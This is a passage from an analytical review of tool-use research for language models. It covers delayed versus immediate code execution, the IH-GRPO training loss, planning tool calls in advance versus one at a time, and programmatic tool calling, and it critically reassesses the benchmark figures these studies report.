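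Results vary widely between individual cases. In the number-erasing problem, the loop used 9,478 tokens, compared with 13,912 without a tool. In the physics problem, it used 19,040 tokens, compared with 11,720 without a tool, and produced the wrong answer. The printed transcripts are somewhat mixed up. The one for the number-erasing problem opens with a passage from another case, about decoding a radio-style signal.

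With a budget below about 8,000 tokens, the loop could do worse than having no tool. A likely reason is that a loop spends tokens writing code and reading outputs before it has an answer, so a tight limit cuts it off with little progress. The loop's advantage therefore depends on the budget, which the averages in the accuracy table don't show. A single program doesn't need tokens for a second round, so it may be the safer choice when the budget is small.

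Later work supports the finding that tool access shortens written reasoning. *ReVision* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B on six sets of questions about images. With tools, the model wrote 60.5% to 89.8% fewer reasoning tokens in each turn that contained reasoning. Its total reasoning tokens per question fell by 31.3% to 65.2% on five of the sets but rose by 8.6% on the sixth, because it spread shorter passages over more turns. In *TIDE-Bench*, tools also reduced token use on MATH and Omni-MATH, without a matching gain in accuracy. Shorter reasoning uses less compute but may leave out steps the model needed.

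Token counts also understate the computation a loop requires. When a model pauses for a tool, the server may lose its stored record of the text so far and have to process all of it again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) introduces a measure of efficiency that includes this reprocessing. In a simulation of a busy server, it predicted waiting times much better than token counts did. Because ReasonZoo's measures are based on token counts, they probably make the loop look more efficient than it is.

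*Beyond Accuracy* also found that wrong attempts used more compute than right ones at every difficulty level of MATH, and treats this as evidence that inefficient reasoning, rather than difficulty, drives up compute use. But problems within one level still differ in difficulty, and a model stuck on a hard one will naturally keep calling the tool.

### Right without the tool, wrong with it

An average gain in accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. If a tool corrects 12 wrong answers in 100 problems and makes 7 right answers wrong, accuracy rises by 5 points, the same as if it had corrected 5 and made none wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared answers with and without tools problem by problem, to see where the gains came from. They give figures for the gains but not for the share of answers that were right without tools and wrong with them, which they call notable.

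DeepSeek-R1's average score fell 5.3 points when it wrote a single program, so at least 5.3% of its answers, with the categories weighted equally, must have gone from right to wrong. The share is higher if using a program also corrected any wrong answers.

Some of these changes have nothing to do with the tool's output. In one test in *Nudgeability* (2026), models answered multi-step questions first without a tool, then with one available. The comparison covered only the questions that a model answered without calling the tool in the second run. Of the 411 that Qwen3-8B had first answered correctly, 33 (8.0%) became wrong when the prompt mentioned a tool. Of the 177 it had first answered incorrectly, 21 became right. Across eight models, between 3.0% and 21.0% of the correct answers became wrong.

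An analysis that attributes every right-to-wrong change to the tool therefore overstates the harm from the tool's results. It needs a baseline for how often answers change when the model makes no tool call. The exact rates would differ for mathematics, since the questions in this test are about facts found in text.

In their 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues measured the losses by giving three models Python and Wikipedia on four multiple-choice sets and recording the probability each model assigned to every option before and after a tool result. For their main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a tool result raised the probability of the right option by 17.2 points on average. But in the 11,521 cases where the model already gave the right option at least 80%, that probability fell by 15.5 points on average, and 15.9% of the results turned a right answer into a wrong one.

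Some of that fall is expected, because a probability near 100% has more room to drop than to rise. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the observed changes among cases of similar difficulty from the same test set. In the shuffled data, the right option's probability fell from above 50% to below it in 10.3% of the high-confidence cases, compared with 16.3% in the real data. About 6 percentage points of the effect remain after this check.

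In one of their examples, the tool made no error. The question asks for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85, or C(85, 82). This equals C(85, 3), or 98,770, and the correct option lists both forms. The model gave that option a probability of 99% before it called Python. The program returned 98,770 for both expressions and confirmed that they were equal. The model then switched to an option with only the number, on the grounds that a single value was more direct.

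The 17.2-point average rise also does not show that calling a tool works better than continuing to reason in text, because it compares the same model just before and just after a tool result, partway through an attempt. Tools look less helpful when complete attempts are compared. Zhao and colleagues compared one attempt with tools and one without on each question, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's two answers differed on 6,975 questions. Both answers were wrong in 43.7% of these cases. The other rates they published imply that only the answer without tools was right in about 30%, and only the answer with tools in about 27%. On these question sets, then, the model lost slightly more correct answers by using tools than it gained.

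Because the two kinds of attempt fail on different questions, choosing well between them raises accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested a rule that picks whichever attempt ends with its probability more concentrated on one option. With one attempt of each kind, the rule scored 57.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, against 53.6% for choosing at random when the attempts disagreed. Both methods chose from the same two attempts, so extra sampling cannot explain the difference. *ReVision* reports that combining one attempt of each kind beat either alone on five of its six sets, though having a second attempt may account for part of that gain.

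## Letting the model choose when its code runs

In the experiments so far, the harness ran each program as soon as the model wrote it, whether or not the model needed the output yet. One practical reason for this rule is that a model that keeps writing after a code block may invent the output (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *SimpleTIR*).

Wang and colleagues argue in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* that the rule often runs code too early. Their method, IH-GRPO, lets the model write code without running it and emit a special token to get the result. This makes the model its own planner, although a narrow one. It decides as it goes along whether to run what it has written, whereas a planner that writes the whole plan first chooses every call in advance.

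### A definition that returned nothing

One of their examples asks for the largest set of integers from 1 to 2017 in which no two differ by a prime number. Under immediate execution, Qwen3-8B planned a greedy search, which goes through the numbers in order and keeps each one that doesn't differ by a prime from any number already kept. The model first defined a function to test for primes. The harness ran the definition, which prints nothing, and the model answered "None".

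Under delayed execution, the same model started from the facts that two odd or two even numbers differ by an even number and that 2 is the only even prime. It therefore looked for the largest set of odd or even numbers with no two exactly 2 apart. It defined a function for this without running it, wrote a second block that used the function, and then ran both. The output was 505, the correct answer.

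Waiting would not have made the first attempt succeed, however. The greedy search keeps 1, 2, 10 and 11, then rejects every number from 12 to 25. The set can include at most two of any eight consecutive integers, so the search would have found at most 502 numbers. The second attempt succeeded mainly because the model noticed the role of even differences before it wrote any code.

Wang and colleagues measured how often such interruptions happen in 768 responses sampled from Qwen3-8B. Unexpected outputs interrupted 4.98% of responses under immediate execution and 0.68% under delayed execution. GPT-5.5 labelled the responses, and its labels matched a manual check of a random tenth. That tenth was only about 77 responses, which would contain about four interruptions at the higher rate and one or none at the lower. The check could catch gross mislabelling but can't confirm a figure as small as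 0.68%. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 768, so the totals behind them are also unclear.

If the rates are right, delaying execution prevents interruptions in about 4.3% of responses. If those responses would otherwise have failed but instead succeeded about 62% of the time, roughly the trained 8B model's average score under immediate execution, accuracy would rise by about 2.7 points.

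Wang and colleagues give two more pairs of attempts, but the timing of execution does not directly explain either failure. In one, the model had to find a football team's chance of earning at least six points from three matches, with probabilities of 0.5 for a win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.2 for a loss in each match. Under immediate execution it counted 7 favourable sequences out of 27, as if all were equally likely, and answered 0.26 instead of 0.5. In the other, it wrote the average of 10, 30, 40, 70 and 90 as 50 instead of 48 and passed the wrong figure to Python. Wang and colleagues say that delaying execution let the model split these calculations into smaller blocks of code. That may be true, but one pair of attempts is not enough to distinguish this effect from chance.

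### Which code can wait

Wang and colleagues classify steps by how their results affect the reasoning that follows. The table applies their three types to the Fibonacci problem, in which the model tried to find the remainder when a number very far along the Fibonacci sequence is divided by 7.

| Step type | Role of the result | When to run it | In the Fibonacci problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Does not affect the next stretch of reasoning | Can wait | Defining a fast-doubling function |
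| Branching | Determines what the model does next | At once | Printing forty remainders to look for a repeating pattern |
| Output | Gives the final answer | At once | Computing the remainder at index 10^18 + 3 |

The harness runs nothing by default. It stores each code block until the model emits the execution token, then joins all the blocks stored since the last execution into one script. The prompt for this setting contains a small example, which asks for the sum of the squares of the two smallest odd numbers in the list 10, 4, 7, 1, 3, 5, 8:

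1. The model writes a block that picks out the odd numbers. The harness stores it.
2. The model writes a block that sorts them. The harness stores it.
3. The model writes a block that squares the first two, adds them and prints the result. It then emits the execution token.
4. The harness runs the three blocks as one script and returns 10.

Delay also gives the model a chance to reconsider code before running it. In one case, Qwen3-8B, after training with IH-GRPO, had to list the numbers up to 999 whose digits sum to 6 and find what share of them are divisible by 11. It wrote a program, decided that the program would miss reorderings such as 132, and wrote another. The first program was correct, although Wang and colleagues present this as the model catching its own mistake. It would have found the same 28 numbers as the second, including 132. Four of the 28 are divisible by 11, so the model's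 final answer of 1/7 was right.

Because the harness joins every stored block, it runs an abandoned draft along with the next program, and a bug in the draft can crash code that would otherwise have worked.

### From two decisions to one extra token

The choice between continuing and executing suggests a policy with two levels. A high-level policy decides whether to run the stored code. If it decides not to, a low-level policy chooses the next token of text or code. Let θ₀ be the high-level policy's score for continuing, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on the low-level policy's scores for the ordinary tokens. Then:

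P(continue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ₀))

P(token i) = P(continue) × e^(θᵢ) / (sum of e^(θ) over ordinary tokens)

An ordinary language model has no separate high-level policy. It gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities in one step. If β₀ is the score of the execution token and Z is the sum of e^β over all the other tokens, then:

P(execute) = e^(β₀) / (e^(β₀) + Z)

P(token i) = e^(βᵢ) / (e^(β₀) + Z)

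The second expression can be split into two factors:

P(token i) = [Z / (e^(β₀) + Z)] × [e^(βᵢ) / Z]

The first factor is the chance of continuing, and the second is the chance of token i given that the model continues. So a model with an execution token already behaves like a two-level policy, with θᵢ = βᵢ and θ₀ = ln Z − β₀.

Suppose the execution token has a score of 0, so e^(β₀) = 1, and the only other tokens, A and B, have e^β equal to 2 and 1. Then Z = 3. The chance of executing is 1/4, and the chances of A and B are 1/2 and 1/4. In the two-level version, θ₀ is ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives a 3/4 chance of continuing. Token A then has a chance of 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as before.

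### What the added loss does

The two versions start with the same probabilities, but training changes them differently. Suppose the model executes and the attempt earns an advantage of +1. In the two-level policy, the update changes only the decision to execute, and A remains twice as likely as B. The ordinary model chooses among all the tokens at once, so the update raises the execution token's score and lowers the scores of A and B by different amounts. Wang and colleagues add a term to the loss that cancels this side effect. The table shows one update with a step size of 1, far larger than in real training, to make the changes visible.

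| | Before | Ordinary update | Update with the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 25.0% | 51.5% | 41.4% |
| Token A | 50.0% | 29.5% | 39.1% |
| Token B | 25.0% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Ratio of A to B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

When the model picks an ordinary token instead, the correction changes the scores of A and B as if the execution token were not among the choices. An exact match also requires a small adjustment to the execution token's score, which Wang and colleagues omit because it is close to zero at the small learning rates they use.

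Leaving out GRPO's clipping, the added term for each token is λ × advantage × c, where the weight λ sets the term's strength. The factor c is γ log Z for the execution token and γ log Z − log Z for any other token. Here γ is the chance of continuing, which training treats as a constant.

The theorem behind the method needs λ to be 1, but the experiments used values between 0.0001 and 0.01. At λ = 0.001, the value for the two smaller models, the term cancels only about a thousandth of the side effect, so the trained model does not learn as the two-level policy would. The proof also treats each score as a number that training can change independently, while in a real model all the scores come from shared weights. The theorem motivates the term but doesn't establish why it would raise accuracy with such a small λ.

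### Delay or the new loss

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with the long thinking mode switched off. Averaged over six mathematical test sets, IH-GRPO beat the strongest baseline by 1.87 percentage points on the 1.7B model, 2.16 on the 4B and 2.53 on the 8B. The most useful baseline is SimpleTIR, because its delayed version differs from IH-GRPO only in the loss. SimpleTIR is a form of GRPO that discards any attempt containing a *void turn*, a turn with neither a complete code block nor a final answer.

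| Model | Untrained, no tool | SimpleTIR, immediate | SimpleTIR, delayed | IH-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.4 | 41.9 | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.6 | 62.0 | 63.8 | 66.3 |

In the last three columns, read from left to right, delay adds 1.8 to 2.7 points and the new loss adds 2.0 to 2.5, so each accounts for about half of the gain. Delay's effect is less stable than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues also tested it with Dr.GRPO and DAPO, two other variants of GRPO. Delay raised the score in seven of the nine comparisons across the three methods and three model sizes, but the changes ranged from −3.2 to +2.9 points and averaged only +0.8.

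The new loss looks more consistent. IH-GRPO beat delayed SimpleTIR on all six test sets at all three sizes. But the six scores for each size come from the same trained model, so these are three comparisons rather than eighteen. Training noise could also be large. Wang and colleagues say their DAPO baseline behaves much like SimpleTIR because the two share many training settings. Yet on the 1.7B model, DAPO scored 2.9 points higher than SimpleTIR with immediate execution and 3.0 lower with delay. If two nearly identical methods can differ by 3 points, a gain of 2 points from one training run is weak evidence. Repeated training runs would settle the question, but the paper gives only one result per method.

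The test sets add to the uncertainty because four of the six have only 30 or 40 problems each, yet those four make up two-thirds of the average.

The immediate and delayed execution conditions also used different prompts. The prompt for delayed execution told the model to treat the session as a notebook in which variables persist, to spread its code over several steps, and to replace complex calculations with code. It included the worked example about odd numbers. The prompt for immediate execution came from SimpleTIR. It asked for complete scripts and offered a function for submitting the final answer from inside the code. Wang and colleagues found that models under immediate execution often left code to the end, sometimes using it only to produce the answer. They attribute this to the timing of execution, but the prompt may also have encouraged it. They tried a second prompt for delayed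 execution and found little difference, but it gave nearly the same instructions in other words.

The models ran code more often when execution was delayed. The 8B model trained with delayed SimpleTIR executed code 1.28 times per attempt, against 0.66 with immediate execution. The 1.7B model under immediate execution had almost stopped calling the tool, with an average that rounds to zero. Its 2.7-point gain from delay therefore mostly reflects the difference between a model that uses Python and one that does not. *ASTER* (2026) uses the term *interaction collapse* for training that settles into shallow tool use, and recommends starting reinforcement learning from examples with many calls.

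IH-GRPO averaged 0.56, 1.14 and 1.35 executions on the three models, so most attempts, as with ToRA, can have had only about one. The models probably tended to write a single program in pieces, with reasoning between them, and rarely changed their plans in response to results. Raising the limit from 3 executions to 10 generally improved scores, so some problems seem to benefit from more rounds.

In the other ablations, which varied the settings of IH-GRPO, performance changed little across the tested values of λ or when a generic marker replaced Qwen3's own token for tool calls. Models trained on only part of the data did worse than their untrained versions, which suggests that they need considerable training before the tool helps.

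### An external controller

Wang and colleagues also built the two-level policy directly, in a version called EH-GRPO. After each code block, a small separate network reads the language model's internal state and decides whether to run the code. This network learns from the same reward for correct answers.

The controller scored 44.0% on the 1.7B model, 56.6% on the 4B and 62.2% on the 8B, which is 2.6, 7.2 and 4.1 points below IH-GRPO. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the internal state, which they think carries too little information for the decision. The controller also rarely allowed code to run, averaging 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24 executions per attempt. The result is evidence against this controller but only weak evidence against separate planners in general, since a larger one could read the problem and the code directly.

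By the same figures, little of the improvement on the 8B model depended on running code. The untrained model scored 44.6% without a tool, and EH-GRPO scored 62.2% although at most 24% of its attempts could have run any code. IH-GRPO ran code far more often and scored 4.1 points higher than EH-GRPO. Most of the gain from training must have come from better reasoning in text, or from writing out code without running it.

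### The case for calling early

Other researchers have pushed models to call Python sooner. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu noted that models tend to do most of their reasoning in text and call the interpreter only for a last calculation or check. They suspected that earlier calls would encourage exploration.

Their first version added a reward for calling early, and training collapsed. When all eight attempts at a problem are correct, the correctness rewards cancel out and only the differences in timing remain. GRPO then scales these differences up until they are as large as differences in correctness would be, so it penalizes about half the correct attempts just for calling later than the rest.

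Their solution, ASPO, calculates the usual advantage first and then adjusts it for correct attempts that contain code:

adjustment = δ × (position of first call − average position) / average length

In the milder version, δ is −2.0 and the adjustment cannot exceed 70% of the original advantage. Suppose three of eight attempts are correct, each with an advantage of 1.29. They first call Python after 1,000, 4,000 and 7,000 tokens, and the average length is 8,000 tokens. The attempt with the earliest call gains 0.75 and ends with 2.04, while the one with the latest call loses 0.75 and ends with 0.54. Because of the 70% limit, every correct attempt keeps a positive advantage, so training never discourages a correct answer for calling Python late.

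On AIME 2025, ASPO moved the first code call from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and code rounds per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Accuracy was not significantly different from the baseline.

The model learned to use code early and often even though its code ran immediately, so immediate execution does not force models to leave code to the end. But more than twice as many rounds brought no measurable gain. The test had 30 problems with 16 attempts each, so a 2-point gain, the size Wang and colleagues report, would have been hard to detect.

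Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, also treat late use of code as a fault. They describe models that work through a tedious calculation in text and then repeat it in Python. To correct this, they took 30 AIME problems and inserted hints by hand at the points where the model began calculating, suggesting that it use code instead. They also added hints instructing it not to recheck Python's arithmetic.

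After training from these examples, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 81.3% on five test sets, against 77.5% for the text-only model it started from. A version trained on examples with one general hint at the start, to use several Python calls, scored slightly higher, at 81.8%. The carefully placed hints mainly shortened the output, which used about 30% fewer tokens than reasoning without a tool. Li and colleagues' objection to writing code late is compatible with Wang and colleagues' case for delaying execution, because a model could write code early and still wait to run it.

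*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) challenges delaying code execution more directly. Its model, THINC, writes a brief plan and then solves the problem through a series of code blocks, with no text between them. Each block runs as soon as it is written, and the next builds on its output. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 78.1% on five competition sets, against 73.8% for ASTER-4B, which starts from the same base model but reasons in text between calls. THINC also made fewer calls, 6.1 per attempt against 11.1. THINC works almost entirely from code outputs, so its higher score suggests that frequent outputs are not harmful in themselves.

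THINC's lead over ASTER-4B is uncertain. Hwang and colleagues measured ASTER-4B at 78.8% on AIME 2024 and 73.1% on HMMT 2025, another competition, while *ASTER* reports 85.8% and 77.1%. Using the higher figures, THINC leads by 2.5 points instead of 9.5 on AIME 2024 and trails by 3.1 on HMMT 2025.

Running code early can also expose errors sooner. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Executing as You Generate*, built EAGER, a harness that runs each Python statement as soon as it is complete, while the model writes the rest. On programs without errors, this cut total waiting time by up to 37.3%. When a statement fails, EAGER can stop the model and return the error immediately. On data-analysis tasks, this raised the model's success in repairing its code by up to 44.3 percentage points, probably because the model had not yet written more code on top of the mistake. With delayed execution, an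 error in the first stored block stays hidden until the whole script runs.

EAGER makes an exception for bare function definitions, holding each one until the next statement that does some work. Sun and colleagues adopted this rule to save time, not to protect the model's reasoning, and it needs no training. A similar rule in a mathematical harness would have prevented the empty output that ended Qwen3-8B's attempt in the "None" example. Wang and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so their results do not show how much a trained execution token adds to a harness that recognises definitions.

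## Planning every call in advance or one call at a time

A separate planner, unlike a model with an execution token, can choose every call before the first one runs. This saves compute because the model doesn't reprocess the whole text after each call. The reason to read outputs between calls is that later calls depend on earlier results and many errors show up only in the output.

A plan can handle some of this dependence. If a later call only needs a value from an earlier one, as when one step finds the factors of a number and the next adds them up, the planner can leave a placeholder for the software to fill in. But if the earlier result determines what kind of step should come next, the planner has to predict that result.

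### A plan as a graph

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, illustrate a full plan with a question: does Google or the parent company of Instagram have more employees? The plan has four calls:

- a₁ looks up Google.
- a₂ looks up Instagram.
- a₃ finds the parent company of whatever a₂ returns.
- a₄ compares the employee numbers of the companies from a₁ and a₃.

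The calls can be drawn as points in a graph, with an arrow from each call to any call that uses its output: a₁ → a₄, a₂ → a₃ and a₃ → a₄. The arrows never form a loop, so this is a *directed acyclic graph*. No arrow leads to a₁ or a₂, so they can run at the same time. The *depth* of the graph is its longest chain of dependent calls, here three. Its *breadth* is the number of calls divided by the depth, here 4/3.

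### Training a planner

In *Beyond ReAct*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 models to write such graphs. They argue that a model choosing one call at a time picks whichever call looks best at that moment and misses the structure of the whole task.

To create training data, the model DeepSeek-V3 drew up graphs of calls from a library of 4,535 tools and wrote a user question to fit each graph. It then planned again from the question alone, and this new graph became the reference answer. The planners first learned to imitate 3,000 of these examples. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on a smaller set of questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly only some of the time.

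The reward for a plan was:

- −10 if its syntax was invalid or its arrows formed a loop
- −2 if some calls were cut off from the rest
- otherwise 5 × F1, plus 5 if the graph matched the reference exactly

F1 combines the share of the planner's arrows that are correct with the share of the reference arrows that it found. If a planner answers the Google question with a₂ → a₄ in place of a₃ → a₄, two of its three arrows are correct and it has found two of the three reference arrows, so F1 is 2/3 and the reward is 3.3. The exact graph gets a reward of 10. No tools run during this training, so the planner learns to reproduce reference plans, whether or not they lead to correct answers.

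On 500 hard test questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter planner produced an exact match to the reference graph 31.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for GPT-4o. Imitation alone had reached 29.5%, so reinforcement learning added only about 12 matching plans. Exact matching is also a doubtful measure of quality, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references but reproduced only 8.2% of them when Wei and colleagues tested it. Probably several graphs would work for many of these questions, and the trained planners had learned which one the references used.

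The more useful test is whether the plans solve tasks. StableToolBench is a collection of tasks that require calling online services, and it uses stored and simulated responses to keep results stable. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o carry out their planner's graphs and compared the results with those of published systems. The table shows averages across the benchmark's six groups of tasks.

| System | Tasks solved (%) | Model steps per task |
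|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B planner, GPT-4o carrying out the plan | 59.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4, one call at a time (ReAct) | 48.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4, tree search | 70.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5, tree search | 66.7 | 13.3 |
| LLMCompiler, an earlier graph planner | 36.2 | 5.6 |

The planner scored 11.6 points higher than GPT-4 making one call at a time. But the newer GPT-4o carried out the plan, and the table has no result for GPT-4o working one call at a time, so the lead may come from the model rather than the planning. LLMCompiler ran on a weaker open model, so comparing it with the planner is even less informative. Tree search, which lets a model back out of a failed branch and try another, solved more tasks than the planner but took several times as many steps.

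Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that DTA-Llama, which issues several calls at once but reads the results between rounds, has a higher reported success rate. They attribute this to its ability to correct errors along the way, whereas their planner gets only one attempt. DTA-Llama needed 2.4 steps per task, so reading the results added almost no rounds.

### Changing only the planning horizon

Otani and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, using the same model and tools for both methods. They varied only the *planning horizon*, the number of calls the model plans before any of them runs. In the step-by-step condition, the model wrote one call, read the result and wrote the next. In the full-plan condition, it wrote every call at once, and the software ran them. If a call returned no valid result, the model read everything so far and replanned the remaining steps, up to eight times.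 Both conditions allowed 30 tool calls and used the same ten worked examples.

The model answered 929 KQA Pro questions about a database drawn from Wikidata, with 27 tools, and 1,115 questions from GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ about another database, Freebase, with seven tools. It also answered 1,000 items that each combined one to five HotpotQA questions, with a search tool and a reasoning tool. The table shows the step-by-step score minus the full-plan score, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

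| Data set | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Flash | Input tokens, step-by-step ÷ full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | −3.8 | 2.7 to 4.7 |
| GrailQA | +0.1 | −2.3 | +1.7 | −15.4 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| WebQSP | −2.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 | 3.1 to 3.7 |
| GraphQ | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −17.2 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| Combined HotpotQA | +3.2 | −1.2 | +9.8 | −2.6 | 1.4 to 1.9 |

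Without Gemini, 13 of the 15 differences are smaller than 3 points, and they go in both directions. Otani and colleagues conclude that reading every output gives no consistent advantage on well-defined data tasks. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested reasoning tasks without tools and found that the better strategy depends on the task.

The largest exception is Qwen3-235B on HotpotQA, where reading each result raised the score by 9.8 points. GPT-4.1-mini's gain on HotpotQA was smaller but also statistically significant. HotpotQA is the only task here where the tool searches free text, so its outputs are the hardest to predict. But the two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini, gained nothing on it.

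Gemini's large losses seem to come from repeating calls. When it planned one step at a time, it repeated an identical call at least once on 29.3% of GrailQA questions and 35.8% of GraphQ questions, compared with 1.9% and 0% when it planned in full. One question required it to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. Working step by step, it made three failed searches, then sent the third again word for word. When it planned in full, it also hit several errors, but each new plan had to cover the rest of the task, and it moved on to the other director in the question and reworded its searches. Otani and colleagues suggest that planning through to the goal makes a model less likely to retry the same step. However, repetition does not always cause large losses. GPT-5-mini repeated a call on 39.5% of the HotpotQA items and lost only 1.2 points.

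Accuracy fell under both methods as chains of calls grew longer, and the step-by-step method did not pull ahead. It should have done so if dependence on earlier results were the main reason to read outputs. In 12 statistical tests of whether longer chains hurt one method more, only two gave a significant result, and in both the step-by-step method lost more accuracy.

Otani and colleagues also made the tools less tolerant of imprecise calls. In the main experiment, a misnamed database field such as "employees" could still find "employee_counts" because the tool looked for the closest match. Turning off this matching, or returning one search result instead of ten, lowered both methods' scores by similar amounts, mostly under 5 points. Gemini was again the exception, losing 19.0 points on HotpotQA when it worked step by step and 6.5 with a full plan.

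The saving in tokens is easier to establish. On KQA Pro, GPT-4.1-mini used 119,431 input tokens per question when it worked step by step and 43,719 with a full plan. Most of the difference comes from resending the tool descriptions and worked examples at each step. If the server caches this repeated text, a full plan saves less compute than the token counts suggest. Otani and colleagues also report that full plans reduced the output of both reasoning models, but their figures show this only for GPT-5-mini. Gemini produced more output with a full plan on every data set, although the increase was tiny compared with the input saved.

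Two features of the design limit what the accuracy result shows. The full-plan model still reads outputs after a failure, so the experiment compares reading outputs after every call with reading them only when something visibly fails. The step-by-step models also wrote little reasoning between calls, because the software restricted their answers to a list of tool calls. GPT-4.1-mini wrote only 198 tokens per KQA Pro question across all its steps. GPT-5-mini and Gemini could reason before each call, but the other two models had almost no room for the kind of reasoning that helped ToRA.

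### When results differ from the plan

Planning ahead looks less favourable in household and laboratory simulations. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that takes one action at a time with one that writes up to five actions and runs them all without reading the results. The tests used ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which are text-based, and EB-Habitat, where the model works from images. Scores run from 0 to 100, and token use is relative to the one-at-a-time method.

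| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat | Token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.8 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 1 |
| Up to five, results unread | 83.6 | 82.6 | 56.6 | 0.38 to 0.57 |
| Up to five, results checked | 88.6 | 88.9 | 67.8 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

Running actions without checking whether the previous ones worked lowered performance by 5 to 10 points. In one example, the model plans to put a glass cup in an oven and then switch the oven on. The cup can't go in because the oven door is closed, but the next action runs anyway.

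In the checked version, the model writes a short expectation beside each action, such as that the cup moves to the oven. A small program compares the expectation with the actual text, or a vision model does so for images. If they match, the next action runs; otherwise, the software discards the rest of the batch and the model plans again. This version recovered almost all the lost accuracy and still used about 30% fewer tokens than acting one step at a time.

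Zhu and colleagues also tried replanning only when the environment reported a failure, which is close to the rule in the study of data questions. This scored 3.7 points below their method on ALFWorld and 5.2 points below on ScienceWorld, with one model on each. The rule probably misses actions that succeed but leave the environment in an unexpected state. A database doesn't change while a model queries it, which may be why a similar rule was good enough for the data questions.

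The model doesn't write an expectation for actions that only gather information, such as looking around a room, because it would be a guess. The software runs such an action but discards any later actions in the batch that do more than gather information, so the model has to read what it found before acting on it.

### One program that makes many calls

A model can also write its plan as a program. In *programmatic tool calling*, the program calls the tools as functions, and only what it prints comes back to the model. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, uses the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. If the model called the tools one at a time, it would receive more than 2,000 expense items and have to add them up itself. The program fetches the expenses, totals them for each employee, compares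 each total with the budget for that employee's level and prints the two or three names that are over.

In Anthropic's internal tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on a knowledge retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. The announcement gives little detail about the tests, so these figures are hard to assess.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documentation reports that programs cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service and needs only one or two calls in a row per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. The documentation describes the method as a weak fit for tasks where each call depends on the model's reasoning about the previous result.

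A program is more flexible than a fixed list of calls because it can branch. In one of the documentation's examples, the program checks a file's size, then reads the whole file if it is small or requests a summary if it is large. The program can respond to a result the model never sees, as long as the model wrote code for that case.

An independent comparison, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results. It tested 14 models on 309 function-calling tasks, both with ordinary structured calls and with one program. Eleven models did at least as well with a program, but the average across all 14 was slightly lower, at 77.0% compared with 78.6% for structured calls. The average fell because three OpenAI models wrote line breaks in a form that crashed their code. Programs did best when a task needed many calls at once. With structured calls, Claude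 Sonnet 5 made every required call in tasks of up to 70 calls but completed none of the 100-call tasks, while with a program it made all 100 calls.

Patel and colleagues also report an 18.8-point advantage for programs on chains of 12 or more calls. This provides little evidence about the effect of reading outputs, because their tools only return the arguments they receive. In one task, the model has to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The circumference tool never returns a circumference, so the program computes it. The test measures whether models fill in arguments correctly, so it can't measure what a model loses by not reading a real result.

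### Planning in mathematics

Most of this evidence comes from database questions, online services and simulated rooms. In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested mathematics, but on the narrower question of whether it helps to write a brief plan before entering a loop in which the model still reads every output. They turned the steps of worked solutions from MATH into Python functions whose code the model can't see, and counted how many dependent steps each problem needs. The table shows accuracy in percent on their 329 hardest problems, first for the loop alone and then for the loop with a plan.

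| Dependent steps | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 → 35 | 30 → 23 | 45 → 60 |
| 4 | 29 → 23 | 42 → 42 | 48 → 62 |
| 5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 22 | 48 → 54 |
| 6 | 25 → 29 | 37 → 34 | 51 → 59 |
| 7 | 45 → 59 | 41 → 55 | 68 → 77 |
| 8 or more | 0 → 23 | 46 → 23 | 46 → 69 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that planning preserves accuracy more consistently on longer chains. Only the results for Qwen2.5-7B clearly support this, since planning improved its accuracy at every length. Planning mostly lowered the other two models' accuracy on chains of up to five steps, and the gains at seven steps rest on very few problems. The published fractions fit a group of 22, so each gain is only two or three more correct answers. The models tested are also old. GPT-5 scored 99.2% on the main set of problems while calling a tool on only 3.9% of them, so that set can't be used to test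 whether planning helps a strong model.

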